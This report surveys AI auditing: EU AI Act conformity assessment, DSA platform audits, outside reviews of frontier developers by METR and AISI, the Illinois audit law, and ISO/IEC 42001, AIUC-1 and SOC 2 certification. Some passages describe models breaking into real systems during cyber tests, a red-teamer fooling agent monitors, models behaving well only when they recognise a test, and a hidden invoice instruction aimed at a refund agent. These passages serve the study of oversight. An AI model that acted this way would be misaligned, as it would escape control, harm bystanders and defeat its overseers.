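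Finished standards would make self-assessments easier to compare, but they would probably also reduce the number of outside assessments. A maker of facial recognition can avoid a notified body only by applying the standards in full. Some product laws also let manufacturers assess themselves if they follow harmonised standards. Under the amendment, manufacturers of products containing high-risk AI have this option only if standards or official specifications also cover all the AI requirements.

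### How many notified bodies there are

The EU doesn't seem to have published a count of the bodies designated under the AI Act, and the number is probably very small. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, expected that designation in its field might not begin until early 2027, after the EU and national governments had adopted the necessary rules. That would leave less than two years to designate the bodies and assess all the medical AI that needs it. Team-NB complains that legislators had left almost two years largely unused. Its members would earn fees from the work, but a shortage of assessors would also hurt manufacturers, who can't sell their products without an assessment.

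The amendment temporarily allows bodies already approved under certain product laws, such as those for medical devices, to assess AI in those products without a separate AI designation, if their earlier approval covered the relevant competence. They must apply for the new designation by 28 January 2028. According to the amendment's preamble, the temporary power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, which would end it about six months before the duties for these products begin. The operative text, however, sets only the deadline for applying. If the preamble is right, a body still waiting for its designation in the spring of 2028 might have to stop these assessments when manufacturers most need them.

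### What the two systems add to the count

The DSA gives researchers a public list of every service that must be audited, which New York doesn't. By December 2025, 23 of the 25 listed services (92 percent) had published a report for the second round. This suggests that a legal duty can make audits almost universal when the regulator names the companies and the reports must be public. But the listed services are among the largest in the world and can easily afford auditors, so their record is weak evidence of whether a firm with 200 employees would comply.

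These audits will soon matter more for AI. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, reports that the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026, along with the platforms Roblox and Reddit. The amended AI Act also makes the DSA's risk assessments and audits the first step in assessing an AI system that is part of such a service or qualifies as one itself. An outside firm will therefore have to audit ChatGPT's compliance with the DSA every year. If that firm gives no assurance on how the algorithms work, as EY did for YouTube, its report will cover complaints procedures and paperwork but leave out most of what people want to know about a chatbot.

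The AI Act could add far more audits, most of them first-party. A vendor that checks its CV tool against the Act's written requirements and signs a declaration has done an audit in the broad sense. The number of AI audits in Europe could therefore rise sharply in December 2027 even if no more outsiders examine AI than before.

The rise may be slower than the deadline suggests. A maker that has lawfully sold even one unit of a system before its duties start can keep selling the same model without a conformity assessment until it significantly changes the design. A vendor that launches its CV tool in November 2027 could therefore put off the assessment for years, although software makers who update often will find it harder to argue that nothing significant has changed.

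## Outside assessments of frontier AI developers

The companies that build the most capable AI models already let some outsiders look deeper than EY did when it audited YouTube's recommender. These outsiders test models before release, review the companies' own safety reports and try to get past their internal controls. Nearly all of this work is voluntary, so the developer decides who gets access and what they see, and has often had a say in what they publish. Starting in 2028, an Illinois law will require the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

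### Who examines whom

Two government bodies and a few private groups do most of the outside assessments of frontier AI developers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models for dangerous abilities such as hacking. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures how well models carry out tasks on their own and reviews developers' risk assessments. Apollo Research, in London, looks for signs that models deceive people. Brundage and colleagues mention that OpenAI and Anthropic have also assessed each other. Both companies have the expertise to do this, but each has a commercial interest in how the other looks.

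Pre-release testing by AISI and CAISI has found safety problems that developers fixed before launch, according to Brundage and colleagues. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the US government has since widened its testing, signing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

Testing a model reveals little about how its developer manages risk, and outsiders have examined risk management less often than models. METR tried to examine it in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk that AI agents working inside these companies could start operating outside their developers' control. METR noted any case where a company had withheld information that mattered to the report's conclusions.

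Microsoft and xAI have agreed to government tests but took no part in that pilot. Chinese developers such as Alibaba and Moonshot appear in neither group. Many Chinese models have public weights (the numbers that make a model work), so anyone can test them without asking the developer. But outsiders can't see what a developer does with its unreleased models or how well it guards them.

### What an assessor can learn from each kind of access

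Most outside evaluators had access only to a model's public interface at the end of 2025, according to Brundage and colleagues. An assessor with this access who wants to know whether a new model could break into a hospital's network can ask it to try, but it will probably refuse. She then knows that the safeguards withstood her attempts, but not whether the model has the skill, which matters if someone cleverer gets past the safeguards or steals the model.

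An outside assessor with early access to an unreleased model can test it while the developer still has time to fix problems. If the developer also switches off the safeguards, the assessor can measure the model's capabilities directly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 without its usual cyber safeguards, asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

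Nine of 43 runs is 21 percent, but with so few runs the 95 percent confidence interval is about 11 to 35 percent. AISI also tested the model without safeguards and deliberately left its internet connection on, so the figure is not an estimate of how often the released product misbehaves. AISI no longer leaves the connection on by default.

Even with the safeguards off, a model might fail a task because it lacks the skill or because it isn't using a skill it has. The assessor can look for signs of the second in the model's written reasoning. Access to the weights would let her study the model's internal workings or train it further to see whether hidden abilities emerge. Few developers have given outsiders that level of access.

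Internal documents let an assessor check whether the developer's evidence supports its conclusion. For a review in March 2026, METR (2026) received an unredacted version of an Anthropic report, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. In another review, published in May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. Part of the evidence was a survey of how people at Anthropic used the model. METR thought the survey had too few respondents, and answer options that were too crude, to show much about the overall risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no.

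METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's report alone. Saying only that METR "agreed with Anthropic" would be accurate but would leave out its fairly damning view of the report.

Documents describe how controls should work, so an assessor also needs to talk to staff and test the controls. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that watches its AI agents for severe misbehaviour. Playing the part of a misbehaving AI, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026). However, the researcher had planned the attacks in private notes, whereas an AI would have to do much of that planning in text that the monitors can read. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost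 immediately if they had read the notes. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to get past the monitors. An assessor who read only a description of the software would probably have missed both the monitors' weakness and the reason it mattered less than it seemed.

A developer can find problems while preparing for an outside assessment. By the end of July 2026, Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude broke into real systems during hacking tests. In August, while gathering transcripts to give METR, it found a fourth incident in a batch that the search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

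All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. Together with AISI's experience, this suggests that assessors of dangerous abilities need some supervision themselves, because a badly run test can harm bystanders.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how sure an auditor can be of a verdict. The levels would distinguish an assessor who "found no serious problems" after three weeks with the public product from one who reported the same after a year inside the company. They apply to both good and bad verdicts, so an auditor could in principle be highly confident that a company's safeguards are terrible.

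| Level | Time and access | What an auditor could find | What an auditor could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of one model, some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; deeper access to several systems, internal records, staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; policies that staff ignore | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
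| AAL-3, high | Several years; model weights, all relevant records and staff | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; surprise inspections, checks on the hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Money doesn't appear to be the main obstacle to auditing, though Brundage and colleagues call the cost estimates very uncertain. A $1 million audit would cost 0.2 percent of revenue for a company that brings in $500 million.

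The paper judges that current practice reaches AAL-1 at most, and it counts METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first audits at that level. Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts for that review. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies. It projected that AAL-2 would become feasible in the first half of 2026, and that AAL-3 and AAL-4 might become feasible in early and late 2027, respectively, if serious investment began soon. The paper's many contributors include METR staff, so METR had some part in writing the scale that places its own work at the lowest level.

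The paper defines a frontier AI audit as rigorous verification based on deep access, and says that such auditing does not yet exist. Calling AAL-1 an audit is in some tension with that definition, because at this level the auditor takes much of what the company says on trust. The paper concedes that some other fields wouldn't call this an audit. The number of frontier AI audits by early 2026 was therefore either a handful or zero, depending on whether AAL-1 counts.

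The higher levels matter because a test of a public product can miss the risks of internal use and theft. An auditor might confirm that a company's main chatbot refuses to help with cyberattacks without checking the internal version, which has wider permissions, or the poorly guarded server that holds the model weights. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have taken AI research from at least two frontier companies and suspect there are more cases.

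### METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report

METR published one of the clearest examples of an outside review in October 2026. Anthropic had argued that, as of July, its models posed little risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing goals that their developer didn't intend. METR assessed whether that was right and whether Anthropic had shown it.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) builds the argument from eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to be good at doing harm covertly. The next three are that the misalignment Anthropic knows about would do little harm, that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that misalignment which appears only in certain situations would also do little harm. The fifth and sixth are that monitoring and other safeguards would probably stop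 most of the remaining harm. The last two are that Anthropic has thought of enough of the ways things could go wrong, and that nobody is likely to have made a model misaligned on purpose.

Anthropic argues that its models are "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that it has failed to notice. It offers four kinds of evidence: its experience with earlier models, experiments that deliberately trained models to behave badly, an analysis of how it trained these particular models, and tests of the finished models. By Anthropic's own description, each kind alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". An argument like this needs an outside reader to judge whether the combined evidence supports the stronger conclusion.

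If each of the four kinds of evidence cut the odds of hidden misalignment to a third, and the four were independent, together they would cut the odds by a factor of 81 (3⁴). But if they share a weakness, all four together might lower the odds little more than one would. For example, a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could produce reassuring results in several of them at once. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations and says that such awareness may be more common than it believes.

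*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of the report, and the reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. This kind of reassurance doesn't last long, since Anthropic is trying to build more capable models.

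In METR's review, Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods behind the assessment would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers can't see those examples, so they have to take this judgment on trust.

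Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes after Anthropic commented, and these did not affect the conclusions. Still, the veto makes the published reviews harder to interpret as a group. If a developer blocked the worst reviews, the rest would give too favourable a picture, as New York's posted bias audits would if employers withheld bad results.

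On the scale that Brundage and colleagues propose, the review seems to fall short even of AAL-1, which normally includes tests of several versions of the model. The reviewers knew the subject, read one company's case carefully, and found important weaknesses, but they couldn't establish whether the facts in the report were true.

### More access, less published evidence

METR then gained much more access. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a six-person METR team roughly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment staff, along with company hardware and a workspace. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

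Three weeks later METR published the results of a "high-access" study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers go faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it included a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

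The October review, based on a single document, was published without redactions, while the deeper November study had most of its best evidence redacted. Better access gave METR more information but made its reasoning harder for others to check. Brundage and colleagues accept that some of this is unavoidable, and suggest giving the full report to boards, executives and in some cases regulators, and a redacted version to the public. This would help only where a regulator has the right to receive the report and staff who can understand it.

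The access did expose a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it wrote privately. In the public risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. Using the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. Nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

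In the companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But it thought it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. An outsider who had read only the public wording would have had little reason to suspect this.

Some critics think none of this amounts to real oversight. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to the company, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. In financial auditing, an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit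 would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded assessors with the supervisors who work inside some banks, but METR has less power than those supervisors. Even after the 2026 cuts to their powers, US bank examiners can still formally order a bank to deal with certain problems, and the bank can't remove them. METR can publish its opinion but can't require anyone to act on it.

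Yet METR's record doesn't look like that of a captured auditor. In six months it said publicly that one Anthropic report didn't support its conclusion, that another was far from adequate, and that the company may have passed a warning threshold. The arrangement's greater weakness is that it depends on Anthropic continuing to allow it. A developer that expected a worse report could decline to invite outside assessors.

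### What Illinois will require

Illinois will require the largest developers to undergo outside assessments under the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Earlier laws in California and New York generally require developers to assess their risks and disclose how they manage them. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a shift from relying on developers' own documents to independent verification.

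The act takes effect in two stages, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Duties to make disclosures to the state and to protect whistleblowers begin on 1 January 2027. A year later, the yearly audits begin, and large developers must have a published "frontier AI framework" that describes how they manage catastrophic risks. An audit that covers a full year under the new rules can't be finished before 2029.

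The early start of the act's whistleblower channels could help auditors. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that these channels are confidential and open to employees who raise safety concerns. Auditors at the lower assurance levels can't expect to detect deliberate concealment, but an employee who worked on a hidden project could report it.

The audit duty covers frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the preceding year. Revenue is easy to verify but only a rough guide to danger. The threshold would exempt a start-up with $400 million in revenue and the world's most capable model but not a much larger company with a weaker frontier model. Illinois's attorney general and its emergency management and homeland security agency will enforce the act, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.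 Private individuals can't sue under it, so nobody else could enforce it if those two offices lost interest, as New York City's enforcers did with hiring tools.

Levi and colleagues describe the auditor's job as checking that the developer complies with the act. Among other things, the act requires a developer to write, publish and carry out its framework. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the framework must address subjects including risk assessment, cybersecurity, outside evaluations and the company's internal use of its models. But the developer decides much of what it promises in the framework.

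This could repeat a weakness of the EU's platform audits, in which EY checked whether Facebook had met Meta's own definition of "timely". Suppose one developer promises to test every new model for hacking ability and tests nine out of ten. Another promises to test models "where appropriate" and tests two out of ten. The auditor might find a violation only at the first company, although it is far more careful. Letting auditors also judge whether a framework is good enough would avoid this, but the field hasn't agreed on the criteria they would need.

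### Washington's voluntary version

The federal government has so far preferred agreements to statutes. In August 2026 it met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies at the White House to discuss a framework for vetting frontier models before release. The framework is voluntary, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the White House had no plans to publish it and that only a select group of companies knew the details.

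Secret criteria are a weak basis for public trust. If a company announced that its model had passed, nobody outside the group could tell how hard the test was, and a smaller developer outside the group couldn't prepare for it. Keeping some test questions secret makes sense because a developer could train a model to do well on them, but that doesn't explain withholding the general requirements.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 goes further and calls for outside assessors. Because it is an accord and not a statute, it can't by itself impose penalties like those in Illinois. Requiring outside assessment nationwide would take legislation. One proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill to create federal oversight of frontier AI.

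### Does the profession exist?

Bramwell complained that the Illinois act describes a profession that doesn't exist. The complaint is fair if a profession needs exams, licences and a shared rulebook, as in accounting. LegiScan's summary of the bill that the legislature passed mentions rules on access for audits and on reporting, keeping and publishing the results, but no required qualifications for auditors and no register like California's.

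But the act can work without a profession in that sense, because it requires an independent third party that can check compliance. Existing organisations can do parts of this. An accountancy firm could check whether a developer published its framework and reported incidents on time. A security firm could test how well the developer protects its model weights. METR has shown that it can judge whether a risk assessment supports its conclusion, though a court or regulator might ask harder questions about METR's independence than Anthropic did.

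Illinois also needs fairly few auditors. If ten developers pass the revenue threshold and each audit takes a team of six, the size of METR's team at Anthropic, the state needs about 60 people. It may be hard to find 60 who understand frontier models, have no recent ties to the companies and don't hope to work for one next year, but there is more than a year left to recruit them, and the developers can afford to pay.

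New York's hiring law required bias audits before there was an established profession to do them. Within about 16 months of the law taking effect, researchers had found audits by 11 firms. Some of those audits had serious flaws, including one that used random numbers in place of applicants' scores. New York's experience suggests that Illinois is unlikely to lack firms offering audits. The more realistic danger is that a developer will be free to choose a firm that doesn't know how to do an audit.

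## Standards auditors apply and certificates issued against them

An auditor in Illinois will judge a frontier developer partly by promises the developer wrote itself. Other auditors use criteria written by others, such as a city's rules or an international standard, and some issue a certificate. Shared criteria let customers compare companies' results, as long as auditors apply them in much the same way.

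### When two auditors would agree

A criterion is auditable if two competent auditors with the same evidence would reach the same answer. "The system is fair" doesn't qualify. Suppose a CV tool has an impact ratio of 0.67 for women but gives the same score to any two CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. One auditor could call it unfair because of the ratio, while another could call it fair because changing the name doesn't change the score. They would have much less to argue about if the criterion were an impact ratio of at least 0.8 over the past year.

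A criterion isn't useful just because auditors agree on whether it is met. Any two auditors could agree on whether a vendor's AI policy is at least ten pages long, but the answer wouldn't help an applicant.

Accountants already have a standard for this, ISAE 3000, which covers assurance on anything other than past financial information. *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (Brown, 2026) explains that the standard requires criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. The ten-page rule is reliable, because different auditors get the same result, but it isn't relevant. A bias rule that covers sex and ignores race is incomplete. A minimum ratio of 0.65 isn't neutral if the vendor proposing it has a tool with a ratio of 0.67.

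Brown, who works for the audit firm BABL AI, argues that ISAE 3000 and related standards already give AI auditors the rules they need on independence, evidence and reporting. But auditors lack criteria for how AI systems should behave. Most of the criteria they use today were developed for a single audit, so each auditor has to judge whether they are suitable.

The EU's platform audits illustrate the problem. The European Commission modelled them on ISAE 3000 and required "reasonable assurance", in which the auditor gives a positive opinion, such as that a platform complied. Under "limited assurance", the auditor reports only whether it found anything to suggest that the platform didn't comply. But according to Brown, there were hardly any criteria for judging how algorithms behave, so each audit firm had to develop its own. This may partly explain why EY gave no assurance on the design of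 YouTube's recommender.

Auditors also need to agree on how much evidence is enough, because a chatbot, unlike a ledger, may give different answers to the same question. Suppose a criterion allows a customer service bot to leak personal data in no more than one conversation in 1,000. An auditor who runs 300 test conversations has a 22 percent chance of seeing no leak from a bot that leaks once in 200. An auditor who runs 3,000 would expect about 15 leaks from the same bot. To be 95 percent confident that a bot meets the criterion, an auditor needs about 3,000 conversations without a leak. A good criterion would state the number of tests as well as the limit, but Brown notes that auditors have no settled rule for this.

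Auditors cannot apply even a precise criterion without records. For example, they cannot check last March's selection rates if the vendor has deleted the scores. Verma and colleagues report that AI developers often treat documentation as optional and time-consuming, and that the requirements are less clear than in health care.

### Turning a law into checkable items

New York's bias audit law shows how an auditor can turn a legal text into a list of things to check. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) proposes the "criterion audit", in which an independent outsider checks whether a system meets every condition in a published set based on a law or standard. All six authors work for BABL AI, which has used the method on New York hiring tools since 2022.

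They turn the law into 14 criteria with 38 sub-criteria. Eight criteria concern the impact ratios, three governance and three risk assessment. The table gives examples.

| What the city requires | What the company must show the auditor | Would two auditors agree? |
|---|---|---|
| An impact ratio for each group | The ratios, their margins of error, and a justification for any ratio below 0.8 | On the ratios, yes; on the justification, perhaps not |
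| Real data, or test data if there is too little | That the real data are too few, and how it collected the test data | Mostly |
| For any group that the auditor leaves out because it is below 2 percent of the data, its size, its selection rate and a reason | The same three things | Mostly |
| Nothing on governance | That somebody responsible for bias can influence changes to the product | Mostly |

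The city doesn't require the governance and risk items. Lam and colleagues include them because they doubt that a company can analyse bias rigorously if nobody there is responsible for it or has considered how it might arise. For example, recruiters may mostly contact the applicants on the first page of a tool's results. A risk assessment could reveal this, and the auditor could then ask whether the impact ratio should measure who reaches the first page.

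The audit begins with a questionnaire or interviews about how the tool works. The company submits evidence for each item, and the auditor forms a preliminary view. The auditor then verifies the evidence, perhaps by watching an engineer repeat a calculation. The published report gives the result for each criterion and the overall outcome, and the tool gets a certificate stating whether it passed.

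In this version of the method, the company runs the tests and the auditor verifies them. Lam and colleagues argue that auditors who run the tests themselves may not be able to judge their own work impartially. This argument has some merit, but the arrangement also gives the company more control over the evidence. If an engineer repeats the calculation on incomplete data, the auditor will see the same misleadingly favorable ratio. Lam and colleagues concede that direct testing may be a better safeguard against rubber-stamping.

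Auditors still need judgement to apply the checklist, because 12 of its 38 sub-criteria require the company to justify something. Suppose a company explains a ratio of 0.73 by saying that fewer of the women had a forklift licence. One auditor may accept this, while another may check whether the job involves driving a forklift. If two auditors agreed on each of the 14 criteria 95 percent of the time, and their disagreements were independent across criteria, they would reach identical findings on all 14 only about half the time (0.95¹⁴ = 0.49).

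Companies can exploit such differences by looking for the most lenient auditor, which accountants call opinion shopping. Lam and colleagues warn that little prevents this in AI auditing, and that an auditor with stricter independence rules than the law requires may lose business. An auditor with stricter criteria probably faces the same risk. New York employers don't have to pass an audit, so they have little reason to pay for one with 14 criteria when a cheaper auditor will just calculate the ratios.

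### How a company gets an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

Auditors who certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001 have both a standard written by an international body and rules for applying it. *ISO/IEC 42001*, a guide from Estonia's standards body, EVS, describes the standard as the first international one for AI management systems. A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to run some part of its work.

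If the vendor of the CV tool wants a certificate, it first decides what the certificate will cover, which might include the CV tool but not its video interview product. It then writes an AI policy, assesses the risks and the effects on people, and lists which of the standard's controls it uses and why it omits any others. It also has to audit its own management system at planned intervals, so every certified company should be doing some first-party auditing.

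The vendor then hires a certification body. ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets the rules for bodies that certify management systems of any kind. In July 2025, ISO (2025) added ISO/IEC 42006, with extra requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems, meant to help them demonstrate competence and consistency. An accreditation body, usually the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) in the United States, checks that a certification body follows such rules.

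According to the accounting firm Sensiba, ANAB granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024, ten months before ISO published the AI-specific rules for certifiers. General rules for certifiers already applied, but this is still a fairly clear case of practice preceding standards.

The audit has two stages. In stage one, the auditors read the vendor's documents and decide whether the vendor is ready for stage two. If it hasn't yet audited itself, for example, they will probably tell it to do so first. In stage two, they interview staff and examine records to find out whether people follow the documents.

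Auditors examine only a sample of the records, so they can miss violations. Suppose a vendor updated its models 40 times last year and skipped the required risk assessment for four of the updates. If an auditor checks eight updates at random, there is a 39 percent chance of missing all four.

The vendor must correct any serious failure before it gets a certificate, and someone at the certification body who didn't take part in the audit decides whether to issue it. The certificate normally lasts three years. Auditors return at least once a year for a smaller surveillance audit, and the vendor needs a fuller audit to renew.

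AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced an accredited certificate in November 2024 for four AI services: Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe. It completed its first surveillance audit a year later, with no findings. Customers can't assume that the certificate covers Amazon's other AI services.

### What the certificate leaves out

Certification auditors examine how an organisation manages AI. They don't establish whether a particular model is safe, accurate or fair. For example, a customer can't use Amazon's clean surveillance audit to find out how often Textract misreads a form.

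The audit of the CV tool depends heavily on the vendor's own rules. If the rules require a bias test after every update and the vendor skipped one, the auditors should report it when they find it. But if the rules only require the vendor to record the ratio, it can record 0.67 and keep its certificate. This resembles the Illinois problem, in which a developer that promises less can pass more easily.

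Still, a management audit can find faults that a test of the model would miss, such as the retailer's update notices going to a former employee's mailbox. Brown recommends certification for the organisation and a separate assurance engagement for claims about what a system does. The certificate is also not a substitute for meeting the harmonised standards that the EU is still waiting for.

### How many certificates there are

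There doesn't seem to be a reliable public total for ISO/IEC 42001 certificates or for the bodies accredited to issue them. Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), a summary of the 2024 edition of ISO's yearly survey, gives totals for 16 standards, but ISO/IEC 42001 isn't among them. ISO/IEC 27001, a much older information security standard that works in a similar way, had 96,709 certificates.

The next edition counts accredited certificates that were valid on 31 December 2025, according to Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026), so it would omit any issued in 2026. For example, the accounting firm Aprio became a certifier only last July, judging by CPA Practice Advisor's *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* (2026).

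Global STD gives the survey's totals for the quality management standard ISO 9001 as 837,978 certificates in 2023 and 1,474,118 in 2024. The true number is unlikely to have risen by 76 percent in a year, so much of the increase probably reflects which certification bodies reported their data. A sharp rise in AI certificates could have the same cause.

Even an accurate count of certificates wouldn't show how many AI systems auditors have examined, because one certificate may cover a single product or everything a multinational does with AI. The standard is also open to organisations that only use AI, so a very large number could apply. EVS reports that 20 percent of EU enterprises used AI in 2025.

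### AIUC-1 and its pairing with SOC 2

AIUC-1 partly fills the gap that ISO/IEC 42001 leaves, because it includes tests of what a system does. It applies to AI agents, such as one that issues refunds. The company behind it, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), sells certification and insurance for agents. According to Schellman, the standard covers security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and societal impact.

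AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while an audit firm such as Schellman collects the other evidence. The tests, repeated at least quarterly, use thousands of hostile scenarios based on real incidents, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026). For example, a tester might send an AI refund agent an invoice with a hidden instruction to pay the full amount to a new account.

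Quarterly testing is an improvement on a yearly visit. If an update introduces a fault at a random point between tests, the fault will have existed for about six and a half weeks on average when the next quarterly test begins, compared with 26 weeks for a yearly one. But a company that updates its agent every week will release about a dozen versions between quarterly tests, so Brundage and colleagues' warning that an AI audit can become misleading within days or weeks still applies.

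The tests also don't measure how often an agent fails in ordinary use. An agent that fails 2 percent of hostile scenarios might fail much less often with customers, who rarely behave like attackers. Or it might fail more often at a routine task that no scenario covers, such as refunding an order in two currencies.

Unusually, AIUC writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates and accredits the audit firms. For ISO/IEC 42001, separate bodies write the standard, certify and accredit. AIUC's insurance business may encourage it to certify carefully, because it could lose money if it certified a careless agent and then insured it. That incentive is weaker for agents it doesn't insure.

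Sensiba (2026) announced on 4 November that it had become a fully accredited AIUC-1 assessor. According to Sensiba, AIUC updates the standard every quarter to reflect new research and incidents. Audit firms need to keep up with these updates. Frequent revision suits a technology that changes quickly, but certificates issued in January and October may not mean quite the same thing.

KPMG lists itself, Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable among the holders of certificates under the standard. It also says it will join a consortium of more than 250 corporate security leaders who help shape such standards, so it will help shape a standard under which AIUC certifies KPMG's own agent. Such overlap is common in standard-setting, since the people who know most about a technology tend to work for companies that sell or use it, but it is a reason to involve outsiders too.

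There is no obvious total for AIUC-1 certificates either. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, lets companies already on its public registry display their AIUC-1 mark there. Outsiders might eventually be able to use the registry to count some of the holders, though not those missing from it.

In October 2026, AIUC and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) announced they would pair AIUC-1 certification with SOC 2 examinations. The partners call this the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). Their description is a sales claim, but combining the two makes sense.

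In a SOC 2 examination, a licensed accountant assesses an organisation's controls over its information systems. The accountant works from AICPA's Trust Services Criteria (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). In the more demanding version, Type 2, the accountant checks whether the controls worked over a period of months. The client gets a report with the accountant's opinion and usually shows it to customers under a confidentiality agreement.

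Each half of the pairing can find faults that the other would probably miss. An accountant might confirm that two engineers approved every change to a refund agent, even if nobody had ever tested whether it could be tricked. AIUC's testers might find that the agent resists every trick but miss that a former employee still has the password that controls it. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026), whose firm, Schellman, sells both kinds of work, calls the offering a promising step and notes that it includes quarterly retesting. She adds that better methods can't guarantee credible results if the assessors lack expertise or independence.

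AICPA is revising the criteria for the SOC 2 half of the joint offering. It is taking comments on a draft until 15 January 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026). KPMG expects the changes to cover emerging technologies such as AI. Companies that buy the offering this winter may therefore have a somewhat different examination next year.

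### The NIST framework

Many American companies start with the AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. The framework is voluntary, and NIST doesn't certify anyone against it. It divides AI risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and lists outcomes for an organisation to aim for under each.

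Most of the outcomes are too general to serve as audit criteria by themselves. One is that the organisation has evaluated fairness and bias and documented the results. An auditor could check whether the CV vendor did this, but the vendor would meet it whether its ratio was 0.67 or 0.97. NIST deliberately leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will tolerate, which is sensible in guidance for all kinds of organisations but gives an auditor little to enforce.

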